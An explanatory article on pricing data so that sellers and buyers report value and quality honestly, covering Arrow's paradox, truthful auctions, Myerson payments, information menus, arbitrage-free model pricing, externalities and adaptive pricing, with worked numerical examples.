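# Pricing existing data so that sellers and buyers disclose its value and quality honestly

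## Why data is hard to price and what each side can hide

In a data market, people or firms that hold data supply it to others for payment, directly or through a broker. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) includes answers to queries and trained models among the goods, alongside raw datasets. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to pay the publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and that Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year.

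Most such prices are set by private, case-by-case bargaining, where both sides have reason to bluff. A seller can overstate how much money it needs or how good the data is. A buyer can pretend to be uninterested before the sale and disappointed after it. Economists, and later computer scientists, have worked out pricing rules under which bluffing brings no advantage. Much of the difficulty in applying those rules to data comes from how unusual data is as a good.

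### What sets data apart from ordinary goods

A seller can deliver the same file to a hundred buyers and still have it. Economists call such a good nonrival, and Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, point to how society could gain from many firms using the same records at once. But nonrivalry also makes data hard to price. Gathering a dataset may cost a great deal while one more copy costs almost nothing, so competition tends to push the price close to zero, and the seller never recovers the outlay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, had already concluded that once information exists and costs nothing to pass on, it is best to give it to everybody. An owner who tries to sell it without special legal protection may lose the monopoly with the first sale, since any buyer can reproduce the information.

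The worth of a dataset also depends on what data the buyer already has. A record of how many people walk past one shop may forecast demand well but add nothing for a buyer who has the record for the shop next door. Conversely, a list of customers' ages and a list of their purchases may each be of little use until somebody joins them. A seller therefore cannot price a bundle by adding up the prices of its parts.

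Data is also hard to price because buyers use it for different purposes. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, give the example of a hedge fund and a logistics company, for which the same 10% improvement in prediction is worth very different amounts. They define the *prediction gain* as how much the purchased data improves the buyer's model, measured on test data, and the buyer's *value of accuracy* as what it would pay for one more unit of that gain. If a logistics company would pay $1,000 for each additional percentage point of forecasting accuracy and the data adds five points, the data is worth $5,000 to that company. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) uses a similar measure for buyers who want to estimate an unknown quantity. Its unit is precision, which is one divided by the variance of the estimate, and each buyer again has its own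 value per unit.

Two buyers who value accuracy equally and have equally accurate models can still benefit differently from the same dataset. Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024), in *Selling Training Data*, give the example of two firms whose classifiers screen an AI system's responses for harmful content. Firm A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of 100 safe responses and lets 40 of 100 harmful ones through. Firm B's wrongly flags 16 and lets 44 through. Both are right 70% of the time. A supplementary dataset that corrects 55% of the false alarms and all of the misses would raise firm A's accuracy to 95.5% and, by the same arithmetic, firm B's to 96.4%. The difference is small here, but it depends on the mix of errors in each firm's private model, which the seller cannot see.

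The last peculiarity is that the quality of data shows only in use. Arrow described the resulting paradox, in which a buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay once they have seen it. Someone who test-drives a car still has to buy it to get any use from it, whereas a sample of data, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, is worth something even to a person who never buys the rest. Letting a buyer inspect the whole dataset is riskier still for the seller, because whoever can read it can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that even after inspection, nobody can tell from the records alone whether the seller had the right to license them.

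Arrow expected buyers in this position to estimate value from the average worth of similar information in the past. Relying on the average can drive good data out of the market. Suppose half the datasets on offer are worth $100 to a buyer and half are worth $20, and only the owners can tell which is which. Buyers will pay at most the average, $60. If the owners of the $100 datasets won't sell for less than $80, they leave, and only the $20 datasets remain. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

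Leppälä argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that the paradox is overstated. A buyer can know beforehand whether information would be relevant, but may doubt whether the seller can obtain it and will report it reliably. This correction is useful because payment rules can influence a seller's reliability, but it fits some purchases better than others. A firm that wants last year's sales figures for a named town knows what they would be worth if accurate. But if it wants to improve its forecasts with foot-traffic records, it often cannot know whether the records will help until it has trained a model on them, even if the seller is honest.

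### Four facts that only one side knows

Data is *already collected* when its owner has spent the money and effort to gather it. That cost is sunk, so no later price can change it. An owner who refuses to sell can still avoid the cost of preparing the data for delivery, the loss of privacy and the loss of an advantage over competitors.

These remaining costs determine the seller's *reservation price*, the lowest payment at which it would rather share a dataset than keep it. In *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces*, Zhang, Beltrán and Liu (2023) treat the loss of privacy as the main cost when the data describes people. For a firm, the lost advantage may well be the larger cost. Jones and Tonetti argue that companies may hoard data for fear that a newcomer will use it to displace them. So a reservation price can be high even though a copy costs nothing, and an outsider has little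 evidence for judging whether a seller reports it truthfully.

| Hidden fact | Who knows it | The usual lie | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | The seller | Asking for more than the true minimum | The seller gains if the payment rises with the claim; buyers pay more, or a worthwhile sale falls through |
| Quality of the data | The seller, at least in part | Overstating accuracy or coverage; padding the data with invented records | The seller gains; the buyer overpays, and sellers of good data suffer from the distrust |
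| Value of accuracy | The buyer | Understating what better predictions are worth | The buyer gains a lower price; sellers lose income |
| How well the data worked | The buyer, after delivery | Understating the prediction gain | The buyer gains if the payment depends on results; sellers lose income |

Whether sellers and buyers overstate or understate depends on the pricing rule. A seller will understate its reservation price if it must state a low one to take part and its payment does not depend on the price it states. A buyer will exaggerate how much it values accuracy if a higher bid brings better data at no extra charge.

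A payment formula that looks fair does not by itself stop sellers from misreporting. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) simulates a market in which sellers report their cost of sharing data. One formula it tests, the Shapley payment, pays each seller its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the datasets could be added. Under this formula, a seller whose true cost factor was 5 did best by reporting 8.

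A buyer who pays according to how much the data improves its model can misreport either the model's accuracy before training on the data or its accuracy afterward. Suppose the buyer promises $1,000 per percentage point gained, and accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. It owes $20,000, but it can cut that to $10,000 by claiming either that the model started at 80% or that it reached only 80%. Huang and colleagues assume that the contract cannot depend on the buyer's results at all, so the buyer pays before seeing how the data performs.

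### The terms in which economists discuss honesty

A *mechanism* is a published rule that uses participants' reports to decide who gets which data and who pays what. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described markets and other institutions as systems for exchanging messages. Participants may send false messages, so the designer's task is to choose a rule that makes it in each participant's interest to send true ones.

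A mechanism is *truthful* when no participant can gain by misreporting. In the stronger version of this guarantee, honesty is a participant's best choice whatever the others do. In the weaker version, honesty is best only if the others are honest too, and often only on average over what they might know. The weaker version is easier to achieve but more fragile, since a participant who expects others to lie may have good reason to lie as well. It is sometimes the best available, as Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025) show in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*. They prove that no useful mechanism can achieve the stronger version in a market that pays people to collect data.

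The revelation principle explains why economists study only mechanisms that ask for honest reports. Suppose that under some rule each participant has worked out the lie that suits it best, given what the others do. The designer can then write a new rule that takes honest reports, applies those same lies to them and produces the outcome the original rule would have produced. Nobody can do better by lying to the new rule, because it already applies the lie that suits them best. The Academy acknowledges that the new rule may also allow other, worse outcomes in which everybody's expectations support each other.

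Honesty is one requirement among several. *Voluntary participation* means that nobody ends up worse off by taking part than by staying out. A seller who stays out keeps the data, so the payment has to cover the seller's reservation price, while a buyer who stays out keeps its current model, which may already be good. *Budget balance* means that payments to sellers do not exceed what buyers pay, and *strict balance* means that the two are equal. *Welfare* is the total value that buyers get from the data minus what it costs the sellers to share it. Payments cancel out because one side's expense is the other's income. *Revenue* is what the buyers pay.

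These aims conflict even in a simple sale. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $30 and a buyer values the data at $100. Both will report honestly if the buyer pays the seller's stated figure and the seller receives the buyer's, with no sale when the seller's figure is higher, because neither can change its own price by misreporting. But the buyer pays $30 and the seller receives $100, leaving the broker $70 short. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, found a shortfall of this kind in a scheme for a public agency trading with many buyers and sellers. Every modification he considered that reduced the shortfall either relied on outside knowledge of the right price or restored the incentive to misreport. A broker could avoid a shortfall by fixing a price of $50 in advance, but the sale would then fail if the seller needed $60, even if the buyer would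 have paid $100.

### An auction in which honesty pays, and what copying does to it

In Vickrey's second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the only licence to a dataset is worth $100,000 to a hedge fund, $70,000 to a retailer and $40,000 to a logistics company. If all three bid honestly, the fund wins and pays $70,000, which leaves it $30,000 better off.

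The fund cannot gain by changing its bid. Any bid above $70,000 wins at the same price, and any bid below it loses the licence and the $30,000 gain. The retailer cannot gain either, since it would have to outbid the fund and pay $100,000 for a licence worth $70,000 to it. If the winner had to pay its own bid, the fund would be tempted to offer $71,000 and hope it had guessed the retailer's limit correctly.

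Bidders do best by bidding honestly here because each faces a take-it-or-leave-it price set by the others' bids. A bidder's own bid decides whether it buys, but not what it pays. Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues prove in *Competitive Auctions* that when each buyer wants one copy, an auction without a random element is truthful whatever others do if and only if it works this way. The reasoning just given for the fund proves one direction. For the other, if a bidder could win at two different prices by bidding two different amounts, it would always submit the bid that led to the lower price, whatever the data was worth to it, so the auction would not be truthful. The Myerson payment extends the same principle to cases where buyers can receive better or worse versions of the data.

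If the seller instead licenses several identical copies and each bidder wants one, Vickrey's rule charges every winner the highest losing bid. With two licences, the fund and the retailer win and pay $40,000 each. With three licences, every bidder wins, so there is no losing bid and the price is zero. The table compares this with a *posted price*, a take-it-or-leave-it price that does not depend on the buyer's own report. The comparison assumes that sharing costs the seller nothing.

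| How the seller sells | Buyers served | Price each pays | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of one licence | 1 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Auction of two licences | 2 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $170,000 |
| Auction of three licences | 3 | $0 | $0 | $210,000 |
| Posted price of $70,000 | 2 | $70,000 | $140,000 | $170,000 |
| Posted price of $40,000 | 3 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |

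The seller can make the auction work by limiting the number of copies for sale, but in this example a well-chosen posted price brings in more than any of the auctions. The price that earns the most also excludes the logistics company, even though supplying it with a copy would have cost nobody anything.

To choose a good posted price, the seller needs to know what the data is worth to the buyers, which they hide. The seller might collect bids and then charge everyone the single price that would earn the most. If the bids are honest, that price is $70,000. But if the fund bids $50,000 instead of $100,000, the seller's best price falls to $40,000 and the fund saves $30,000. The price falls because three sales at $40,000 bring in more than two at $50,000 or one at $70,000.

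Bidders again have reason to bid honestly if the seller calculates each bidder's price from the other two bids alone. The fund then faces a price of $40,000, the retailer $100,000 and the logistics company $70,000. Only the fund buys, so the seller takes in $40,000, whereas the best single price would have earned $140,000. Goldberg and colleagues prove that every deterministic truthful auction of this type has a comparable shortfall for some set of bids, so they turn to randomized auctions.

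### What proofs, simulations, experiments and markets can each show

A proof applies only to participants who fit its assumptions, but it covers all of them, including kinds nobody has thought of. Goldberg and colleagues assume that bidders understand the rules, pursue their own profit and do not collude. Agarwal and colleagues assume that each buyer comes to the market once, describes its prediction task honestly and does not care who else gets the data, and that sellers cannot alter the quality of their data. Their theorem therefore does not cover a buyer who returns every month and might bid low today to bring down next month's price.

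Simulations can measure what a proof leaves open, such as how far sellers misreport, but the results depend on the costs and datasets that the programmer chose. The seller who does best by reporting a reservation price of 8 when the true one is 5 refutes any general claim that Shapley payments keep reservation prices honest. A thousand simulated markets in which sellers did best by reporting honestly would not prove such a claim, because the next market might differ.

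Unlike people, simulated traders also calculate perfectly. In an experiment with people, the researcher can assign each person a true value, compare it with what that person reports, and count the lies. This is how to learn whether people recognise that honesty is their best choice when a theorem guarantees it. But experiments are artificial. The stakes are usually small, and a student told that a dataset is worth $12 to her may behave differently from a firm protecting its customer records.

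Observing working markets shows what traders adopt and pay when they use their own money. It reveals little about their honesty, because their reservation prices and the value they place on accuracy stay hidden, and most contracts are private. Quality is sometimes easier to check. Zhang, Bi and colleagues cite an investigation of six data brokers that worked with Facebook's advertising system, which found that more than 40% of the attributes they sold about people were inaccurate. That figure doesn't measure dishonesty, because a broker may sell a wrong record without knowing it is wrong.

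## Proofs about buyers: bids for accuracy and menus of versions

A logistics company usually knows what a bad forecast costs, though it cannot say what one shop's foot-traffic records are worth to it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore design a marketplace where buyers bid for accuracy instead of datasets, and the quality of the data each buyer receives depends on their bid.

### A marketplace that charges for accuracy

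Each sale follows the same steps:

1. The market sets a price per unit of accuracy before the next buyer arrives.
2. The buyer submits a prediction task, such as its past records of demand, and a bid, which is what it says one more unit of accuracy is worth to it.
3. The market compares the bid with the price. A bid at or above the price earns the data intact. A lower bid earns degraded data, and the further it falls short, the worse the data.
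4. The market trains a model on that data and measures the prediction gain on test data.
5. The buyer receives the model's predictions and pays according to the gain.
6. The market divides the payment among the sellers and adjusts the price for the next buyer.

When a bid falls short of the price, the market can degrade the data in several ways. It can add random noise to a column of numbers, in proportion to the shortfall. It can also blank out entries at random in a yes-or-no column, so that a bid of $600 against a price of $1,000 leaves about 60% of the entries intact.

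Agarwal and colleagues set one price for the whole collection because the computation needed to find good separate prices grows very rapidly with the number of datasets. A single price also suits a buyer who cares about the forecast's accuracy and not about whose records went into it.

Since the payment depends on the measured gain, the buyer pays nothing for useless data. This partly answers Arrow's worry about goods that buyers can't judge in advance, because the market tests the data on the buyer's own problem before anybody pays.

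### Why an honest bid is best

Charging buyers their bid multiplied by the gain in accuracy would reward them for bidding below their true value. Suppose the price is $1,000 per percentage point, the full data would add 10 points, and the gain is proportional to the share of the data released. A buyer that values accuracy at $600 a point would get six points by bidding $600, but it would pay $3,600, which is all they are worth to it. By bidding $300, it would get three points and pay $900 for something worth $1,800 to it.

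The *Myerson payment* removes the temptation by leaving the buyer part of the money. It equals the bid times the gain, minus the area under the gain curve up to the bid. If h(z) is the gain that a bid of z would bring, a buyer who bids b pays

b × h(b) − ∫₀ᵇ h(z) dz.

In the example, the gain curve is a straight line up to a bid of $1,000, so the area under it is a triangle and the buyer pays half the product of the bid and the gain. The table shows how a buyer with a true value of $600 a point fares.

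| Bid per point | Points gained | Worth to the buyer | Payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3 | $1,800 | $450 | $1,350 |
| $600 | 6 | $3,600 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

For each small gain in accuracy, the buyer pays the lowest bid that would have obtained it. Raising the bid from $500 to $600 buys the sixth point of accuracy and adds $550 to the bill. The seventh point would add $650. A buyer who values each point at $600 therefore does best by bidding $600, which buys the sixth point but not the seventh.

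The general proof is short. Under this payment, a buyer with true value v who bids honestly keeps a net benefit equal to the area under the gain curve up to v. If it bids b instead, it keeps (v − b) × h(b) plus the area up to b. Subtracting the second from the first gives

∫ from b to v of [h(z) − h(b)] dz.

When b is below v, this expression is the area by which the curve lies above the level h(b). When b is above v, it is the area by which the curve lies below h(b). Neither area can be negative if the curve never falls. In the example, the areas are $450 for the low bid and $800 for the high bid, matching the table.

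An honest buyer never loses by taking part, because the area under the curve is never negative. The market fixes the price before the bid arrives, so bidding honestly is the buyer's best choice whatever other buyers do.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove the converse, that if some payment rule makes honest bids optimal, a higher bid can never bring a smaller gain. A buyer with a low value must not prefer the high bid, and a buyer with a high value must not prefer the low one. Adding these two conditions cancels the payments and shows that the difference in values times the difference in gains is at least zero.

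They call this condition mild, arguing that noisier data should not improve a model. On a small test set, noisier data sometimes does improve measured accuracy by chance, and no payment rule can keep bids honest wherever measured accuracy falls as the bid rises. To bill one buyer, the market must also find out how accurate the model would have been at lower bids, which means retraining it on noisier data.

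### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem covers only buyers who come once, and a returning buyer can gain by bidding low. Bidding $300 costs the buyer in the table $450 today. If that brings next month's price down from $1,000 to $750 a point, an honest bid next month will net $2,400 instead of $1,800, a $600 gain that more than covers the $450 loss.

The theorem also assumes that the buyer submits its real task. A buyer can bid honestly and still halve its bill to $900 by corrupting its test records so that the market measures a gain of three points instead of six.

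Finally, the buyer sees only the predictions, never the raw data. Sellers like this because buyers can't copy or resell data they never receive. But the buyer has to hand over its own records, trust the market to measure the gain correctly, and give up reusing the data for later problems. A bank might refuse solely because its customer files are confidential.

Treating the buyer's value as a single number is a further simplification. A firm might pay a lot for the first few points of accuracy and little after that. Agarwal and colleagues can handle this by rescaling the measure of gain, for example by counting 50% accuracy as zero when guessing would achieve it. But their method does not cover a buyer who has separate values for different kinds of improvement, because Myerson's formula does not extend well to more than one number.

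### When one price is not enough

A posted price is a special case of the Myerson payment. If buyers who bid below $600 a point get nothing and all others get the full 10 points, every successful bidder pays $6,000 under the formula, however high its bid.

This simpler rule can earn much more than degrading the data. If one buyer values each point at $600 and another at $1,000, they pay $1,800 and $5,000 under the example's sliding scale, or $6,800 together. A posted price of $600 a point brings in $12,000 and gives both of them the full data. Agarwal and colleagues recall a 1981 result of Myerson's that explains this: when buyers differ only in one number, a seller earns the most by setting a single take-it-or-leave-it price for everything.

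Data buyers also differ in what they want to predict. Suppose satellite images would improve a hedge fund's forecasts by 10 points and do nothing for a logistics company, while foot-traffic records would improve the logistics company's forecasts by 10 points and do nothing for the fund. The fund values each point at $5,000 and the logistics company at $1,000. Pricing the two datasets separately can bring in $50,000 from the fund and $10,000 from the logistics company. If the seller must set one price per point for both datasets, it can charge $5,000 and earn $50,000 from the fund alone, or charge $1,000 and earn $20,000 from both buyers.

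The marketplace uses one price, so it can fall short in the same way. Separate prices would also rely more on the assumption that buyers submit their real task. A fund that trades shipping shares could claim to be forecasting freight demand and pay the logistics company's rate.

### Menus that let buyers sort themselves

In many sales, nobody can measure the buyer's gain from the data, or the buyer won't reveal its task. The seller can then publish a menu of versions at fixed prices and let each buyer choose. This choice replaces a report, and the designer must make each kind of buyer prefer the version meant for it.

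*Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) studies a single seller who knows something relevant to a buyer's decision. In its example, an advertiser is choosing which advertisement to show a visitor, and a data broker knows the visitor's age and income. The information is worth however much more the advertiser expects to earn by matching the advertisement to the visitor than by making its best single guess. The broker would like to charge exactly that amount, but it doesn't know what the advertiser already knows.

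The broker has more options than a seller of ordinary goods. It can sell either of two facts, both, or only whether they agree. It can also sell in stages, revealing a little, taking a payment, and then revealing more. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a single exchange earns the broker as much as any longer procedure if the buyer must complete any procedure it starts. In that exchange, the buyer truthfully states its type, pays once and receives one message. The result also holds for a buyer who can walk away, provided that what the buyer knows is statistically independent of what the broker knows.

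The exception is a buyer who can walk away and whose knowledge overlaps with the seller's. The best price may then depend on the seller's information, so quoting that price reveals some of the information to a buyer who can still leave without paying. The seller may earn more by disclosing the information in several small parts, each with its own payment.

Simple procedures can also be very costly to the seller. Babaioff and colleagues compare selling everything in a sealed envelope at one price with more flexible schemes. In the worst cases, the flexible scheme earns more by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of buyer types. Some of the schemes that earn the most require enormous payments both from buyer to seller and from seller to buyer, which no real buyer would agree to.

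Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018) worked out the best menu for two kinds of buyer. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends their result. Suppose a seller knows whether demand next season will be high or low. A retailer earns $100,000 if its stock matches demand and nothing if it doesn't. Based on private evidence, half of the retailers (the optimists) put the chance of high demand at 60%, and the other half (the pessimists) put it at 20%.

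Without a forecast, an optimist stocks up and is right 60% of the time, so a perfect forecast is worth $40,000 to it. A pessimist keeps its stock low and is right 80% of the time, so the forecast is worth $20,000 to it. The seller could also offer a cheaper product, an alert that never goes off when demand will be low and goes off only half the time when demand will be high.

A pessimist who gets the alert switches to high stock and is always right to do so. This raises its chance of being right from 80% to 90%, which is worth $10,000. An optimist can stock up only if the alert comes, which raises its chance of being right from 60% to 70%, so the alert is worth $10,000 to it as well. If the alert costs $10,000, the optimist gains nothing by choosing it over the full forecast at $40,000.

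| Seller's offer | Optimist buys | Pessimist buys | Average revenue per retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full forecast at $20,000 | Full forecast | Full forecast | $20,000 |
| Full forecast at $40,000 | Full forecast | Nothing | $20,000 |
| Full forecast at $40,000, alert at $10,000 | Full forecast | Alert | $25,000 |

The menu earns more because the two kinds of retailer need to learn different things. If the pessimists put the chance of high demand at 80% instead of 20%, the full forecast would still be worth $20,000 to them. But both kinds of retailer would then stock up by default and want a warning of low demand. Any partial warning would be worth twice as much to the 60% retailers as to the 80% ones. If the seller priced it for the 80% retailers, the 60% retailers would want it too, and the seller would have to cut the price of the full forecast to keep them buying it. A menu would therefore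 earn no more than a single price for the full forecast.

How much a seller gives up by offering only complete information depends on the decision the buyer faces. Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2022) show in *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* that with two possible states and two possible actions, the best menu earns at most twice as much as the best single price for complete information. If the buyers' beliefs are also spread symmetrically around even odds, a single price earns as much as any menu. With more actions, the worst-case gap grows in proportion to their number, even with only two states.

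Part of their argument compares a menu with selling only complete information. If the seller offered only complete information, at the price of any one item on the menu, everyone who would have bought that item would buy the complete information, because it is worth at least as much to them. So no item can earn more than complete information sold alone at its best price, and a menu of five items can earn at most five times as much. A menu that earns far more than the best single price must therefore have many items.

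Zhong (2016) finds in *Selling Information* that when the buyer has a rich range of actions, such as how much to invest, the best menu has infinitely many versions. Each version sometimes reveals with certainty that the true state is the one its buyer thinks less likely. Buyers who are surer of their views buy less information.

The gap can be larger when there are more than two states. Bergemann and colleagues show that with three states and three actions, no fixed limit on the gap holds for every mixture of buyers. But if buyers' beliefs are spread evenly over all the possibilities, selling only complete information is again best. A seller therefore needs to know a lot about its customers before it can tell whether a menu is worth offering. These proofs also apply better to a seller who knows the answer to the buyer's question than to one with a file of training records, whose usefulness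 neither side may know.

### Versions that buyers could combine

A menu works as intended only if each buyer takes one item. In the retailer example, suppose the seller decides independently for each copy whether to send the alert. An optimist could then buy two copies for $20,000 in total and hear of high demand three times out of four. That is worth $25,000 to the optimist, a gain of $5,000, while buying the full forecast at $40,000 would yield no gain.

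Economists call such a trick arbitrage. In *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018) work out which prices prevent it when the product is a trained model. A broker trains the best model once, then sells copies with random noise added to their parameters. Noisier copies are less accurate and cheaper.

A buyer with two independently noisy copies can average them, giving more weight to the less noisy one. The average's precision (the inverse of its variance) is the sum of the two copies' precisions. Chen and colleagues prove that prices are safe from arbitrage exactly when a more precise copy never costs less, and a copy whose precision equals the sum of two others' never costs more than those two combined. So a copy with twice the noise variance of another must cost at least half as much.

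They illustrate this with four versions, of precision 1, 2, 3 and 4. A quarter of the buyers want each version, and they value the four at $100, $150, $280 and $350 respectively. If the seller charges these full values, a buyer can build the third version from the first two for $250, and the fourth from two copies of the second for $300. The table compares some ways to set the prices.

| Pricing rule | Prices of the four versions | Average revenue per buyer | Safe from arbitrage |
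|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | $100, $150, $280, $350 | $220 if nobody combines copies | No |
| Best uniform price | $280 for any version | $140 | Yes |
| Best price proportional to precision | $75, $150, $225, $300 | $187.50 | Yes |
| Best safe prices | $100, $150, $250, $300 | $200 | Yes |

Buyers who combine copies would pay $250 and $300 for the upper two versions anyway, so the seller loses nothing by posting those prices. With four versions, the best safe prices are easy to find by hand. Chen and colleagues prove that finding them is computationally hard for long menus, and they offer a fast method that comes close to the optimum.

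Their proof covers fairly simple models, such as linear and logistic regression, with one kind of noise. It also takes the buyers' values as given, from market research. Buyers have no reason to lie once the price list is set, but they may well have one when they answer the survey used to set it.

The Myerson payment doesn't suit a market where buyers can combine purchases, because it charges more per point as the bid rises. In the earlier example, a bid of $100 costs $50 and releases a tenth of the records. If every purchase released a new random tenth, a buyer using ten names would pay $500 and collect about 65% of the records. A single bid for that share would cost about $2,120. Agarwal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that buyers come once and never receive the data. A market that delivers data could prevent it by releasing the same tenth every time.

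### Buyers who care who else gets the data

The proofs so far assume that each buyer cares only about its own copy. But a trading signal loses its value when every other trader has it. Economists call the harm that one buyer's purchase does to another a negative externality. Since copying data costs nothing, a seller is always tempted to sell to a buyer's rivals as well.

Suppose a dataset would earn each of two rival lenders $100,000, and each would lose $120,000 if the other had it. At any price below $100,000 both will buy, because each is better off buying whatever the other does. Both end up worse off than if the data had never existed, while a seller who charges just under $100,000 takes in nearly $200,000.

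The seller can earn even more by charging both lenders to withhold the data. It tells each lender that the rival will get the data unless the lender pays $120,000. Both pay, so the seller collects $240,000 and sells the data to neither. *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that a seller's maximum revenue rises when firms can pay to keep data from others. Under the paper's assumptions, the best rule sets one threshold for each firm and gives the firm either all the data or none of it. The form of the rule depends on whether a firm privately knows the harm it does to others or the harm others do to it.

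Voluntary participation does little to protect lenders in such a market, because a lender that stays out may lose $120,000 when its rival buys. The threat works only if the lenders believe the seller would carry it out.

There is a limit to how exclusive a sale of advice can be. Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022), in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, consider merchants who must each guess which of two products a customer wants. A merchant with high profit margins will pay extra if its competitors guess wrong, so the seller would like to send it the right recommendation and mislead the others. But merchants can ignore bad advice or do the opposite of what it recommends, so the most the seller can do to a low-margin merchant is mix right and wrong recommendations until they are worthless to it.

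Even that merchant may pay something, because taking part can keep its competitors from being perfectly informed. To design this, the seller needs to know each merchant's margin, which is private. Bonatti and colleagues show that the seller can deal separately with the temptations to misstate the margin and to disregard the advice. A merchant who does both gains no more than one who does only one.

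Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, doubt that buyers could report such values accurately, since firms often learn what data is worth only by using it. They instead study how posted prices can fail. In their worst case, each buyer has a favourite dataset that is worth slightly more to it than the alternatives, but buying it greatly harms everyone else. Every buyer chooses its favourite, and the harm wipes out all the gains.

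Their remedy is a charge on each purchase, equal to a fraction of the difference between the harm the buyer is predicted to cause and the harm it is predicted to suffer. The charges add up to zero across all buyers, so the platform keeps nothing. As the fraction approaches one, each buyer's best choice approaches the one that is best for the group, apart from errors in the predictions. The platform has to estimate the harms itself because buyers, if asked, would have an incentive to exaggerate the harm they are compensated for.

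A seller may compete with the buyer, as when a shopping platform sells demand forecasts to merchants while running its own shop. Falconer and colleagues measure this conflict as the seller's loss when the buyer makes a correct decision, divided by the buyer's gain. If the ratio is one or more, the buyer can never pay enough to cover the seller's loss, so the seller should keep the information to itself.

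Below that level, sales can still be profitable, but fewer buyers may get full information. In the example of the optimists and pessimists, a seller with no stake in the market offers the separate alert if more than a third of the retailers are optimists. If the seller loses $30,000 whenever a retailer stocks correctly, the threshold falls to about 26%. The alert itself stays the same, but competition makes the seller more willing to sell it to the pessimists instead of the full forecast.

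Rivalry among sellers causes another problem, which *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* analyses for buyers who have fixed budgets and can buy any fraction of a dataset. Suppose a large firm has $10,000 and wants only dataset A, while ten small firms have $1,000 each and value A ten times as much as B. If A costs $10,000 and B costs $900, each small firm buys B first and spends its last $100 on a small part of A, so seller A takes in $11,000. By cutting its price to $9,000, seller A can win all of the small firms' money and take in $19,000.

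Seller B then undercuts again, and both prices keep falling. Once A costs about $1,000 and B about $100, seller A earns more by returning to $10,000. Each small firm then buys B first but still spends its remaining $900 on A, so seller A takes in about $19,000 instead of $11,000. Seller B then raises its price too, and the cycle starts over. Limited supply would let prices settle for an ordinary good, but the paper proves that there may be no stable prices for data, even if sellers ignore any price change that would raise their revenue by less than about 36%.

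Sellers can stabilize the market by charging more per record as a buyer takes more of the dataset. The paper proves that there is always a set of such price schedules from which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a uniform price. This guarantee is loose, and buyers must still decide when to buy, which the proofs about honest bidding do not address. A posted price gives buyers no reason to misstate what the data is worth, but they have a reason to wait if they expect the price to fall.

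## Proofs about prices that adapt to a stream of buyers

A market operator does not know what buyers will pay for a dataset it has never sold. It can learn from their bids, but buyers will bid low if they know that a high bid raises the price they pay. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the price before each buyer arrives, so that a bid can affect only the prices later buyers face.

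To see why the order matters, suppose the market can charge $400 or $800 per unit of prediction gain, on a scale where the full data brings a gain of 1. A buyer values that gain at $600. A bid below the price releases a proportional share of the data, and the buyer owes the Myerson payment. At a price of $400, the buyer gets all the data for $200 and ends up $400 better off. At $800, an honest bid gets the buyer three-quarters of the data for $225 and leaves it $225 better off.

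If the market saw the bid before choosing a price, it would respond to an honest bid of $600 by charging $800, which would bring in $225 rather than the $200 it would get by charging $400. But a bid of $500 would bring in only about $156 at the higher price, so the market would choose $400, and the lie would gain the buyer $175. If the price is fixed before the market sees the bid, lying doesn't help the buyer. At $400 the buyer pays $200 whichever bid it makes, and at $800 the lower bid gets it less data than it would like to pay for.

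### Reweighting a grid of prices

The market still has to pick a price in advance, and Agarwal and colleagues do this with a method called multiplicative weights. The market lists candidate prices at even intervals and gives each a weight of 1. For each buyer, it draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to the candidate's weight. Once the bid is in, the market calculates how much revenue each candidate price would have produced from that bid. It divides each revenue by the highest possible bid, multiplies the result by a small step size, and raises the candidate's weight by that proportion.

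The table follows one round with two candidates, a bid of $600, a bid ceiling of $1,000 and a step size of 0.1.

| Candidate price | Data released | Revenue | Revenue ÷ ceiling | New weight | Chance of the next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100% | $200 | 0.200 | 1.0200 | 49.94% |
| $800 | 75% | $225 | 0.225 | 1.0225 | 50.06% |

Each revenue is a Myerson payment, which equals the bid times the gain, minus the area under the gain curve. This is $600 − $400 = $200 at the lower price and $450 − $225 = $225 at the higher price.

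One round barely changes the odds, but the changes compound. After 1,000 buyers who all bid $600, the market would draw $800 about 92% of the time.

Drawing the price at random protects the market from a sequence of buyers that would defeat any predictable price. Buyers still do best by bidding honestly, because an honest bid is best at every price on the list, whichever one the market draws.

### How much revenue the market loses while it learns

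*Regret* is the revenue a market loses compared with always charging the best single price in hindsight. Agarwal and colleagues prove that after N buyers, the regret per buyer is at most on the order of √(log N / N), so it shrinks towards zero as N grows.

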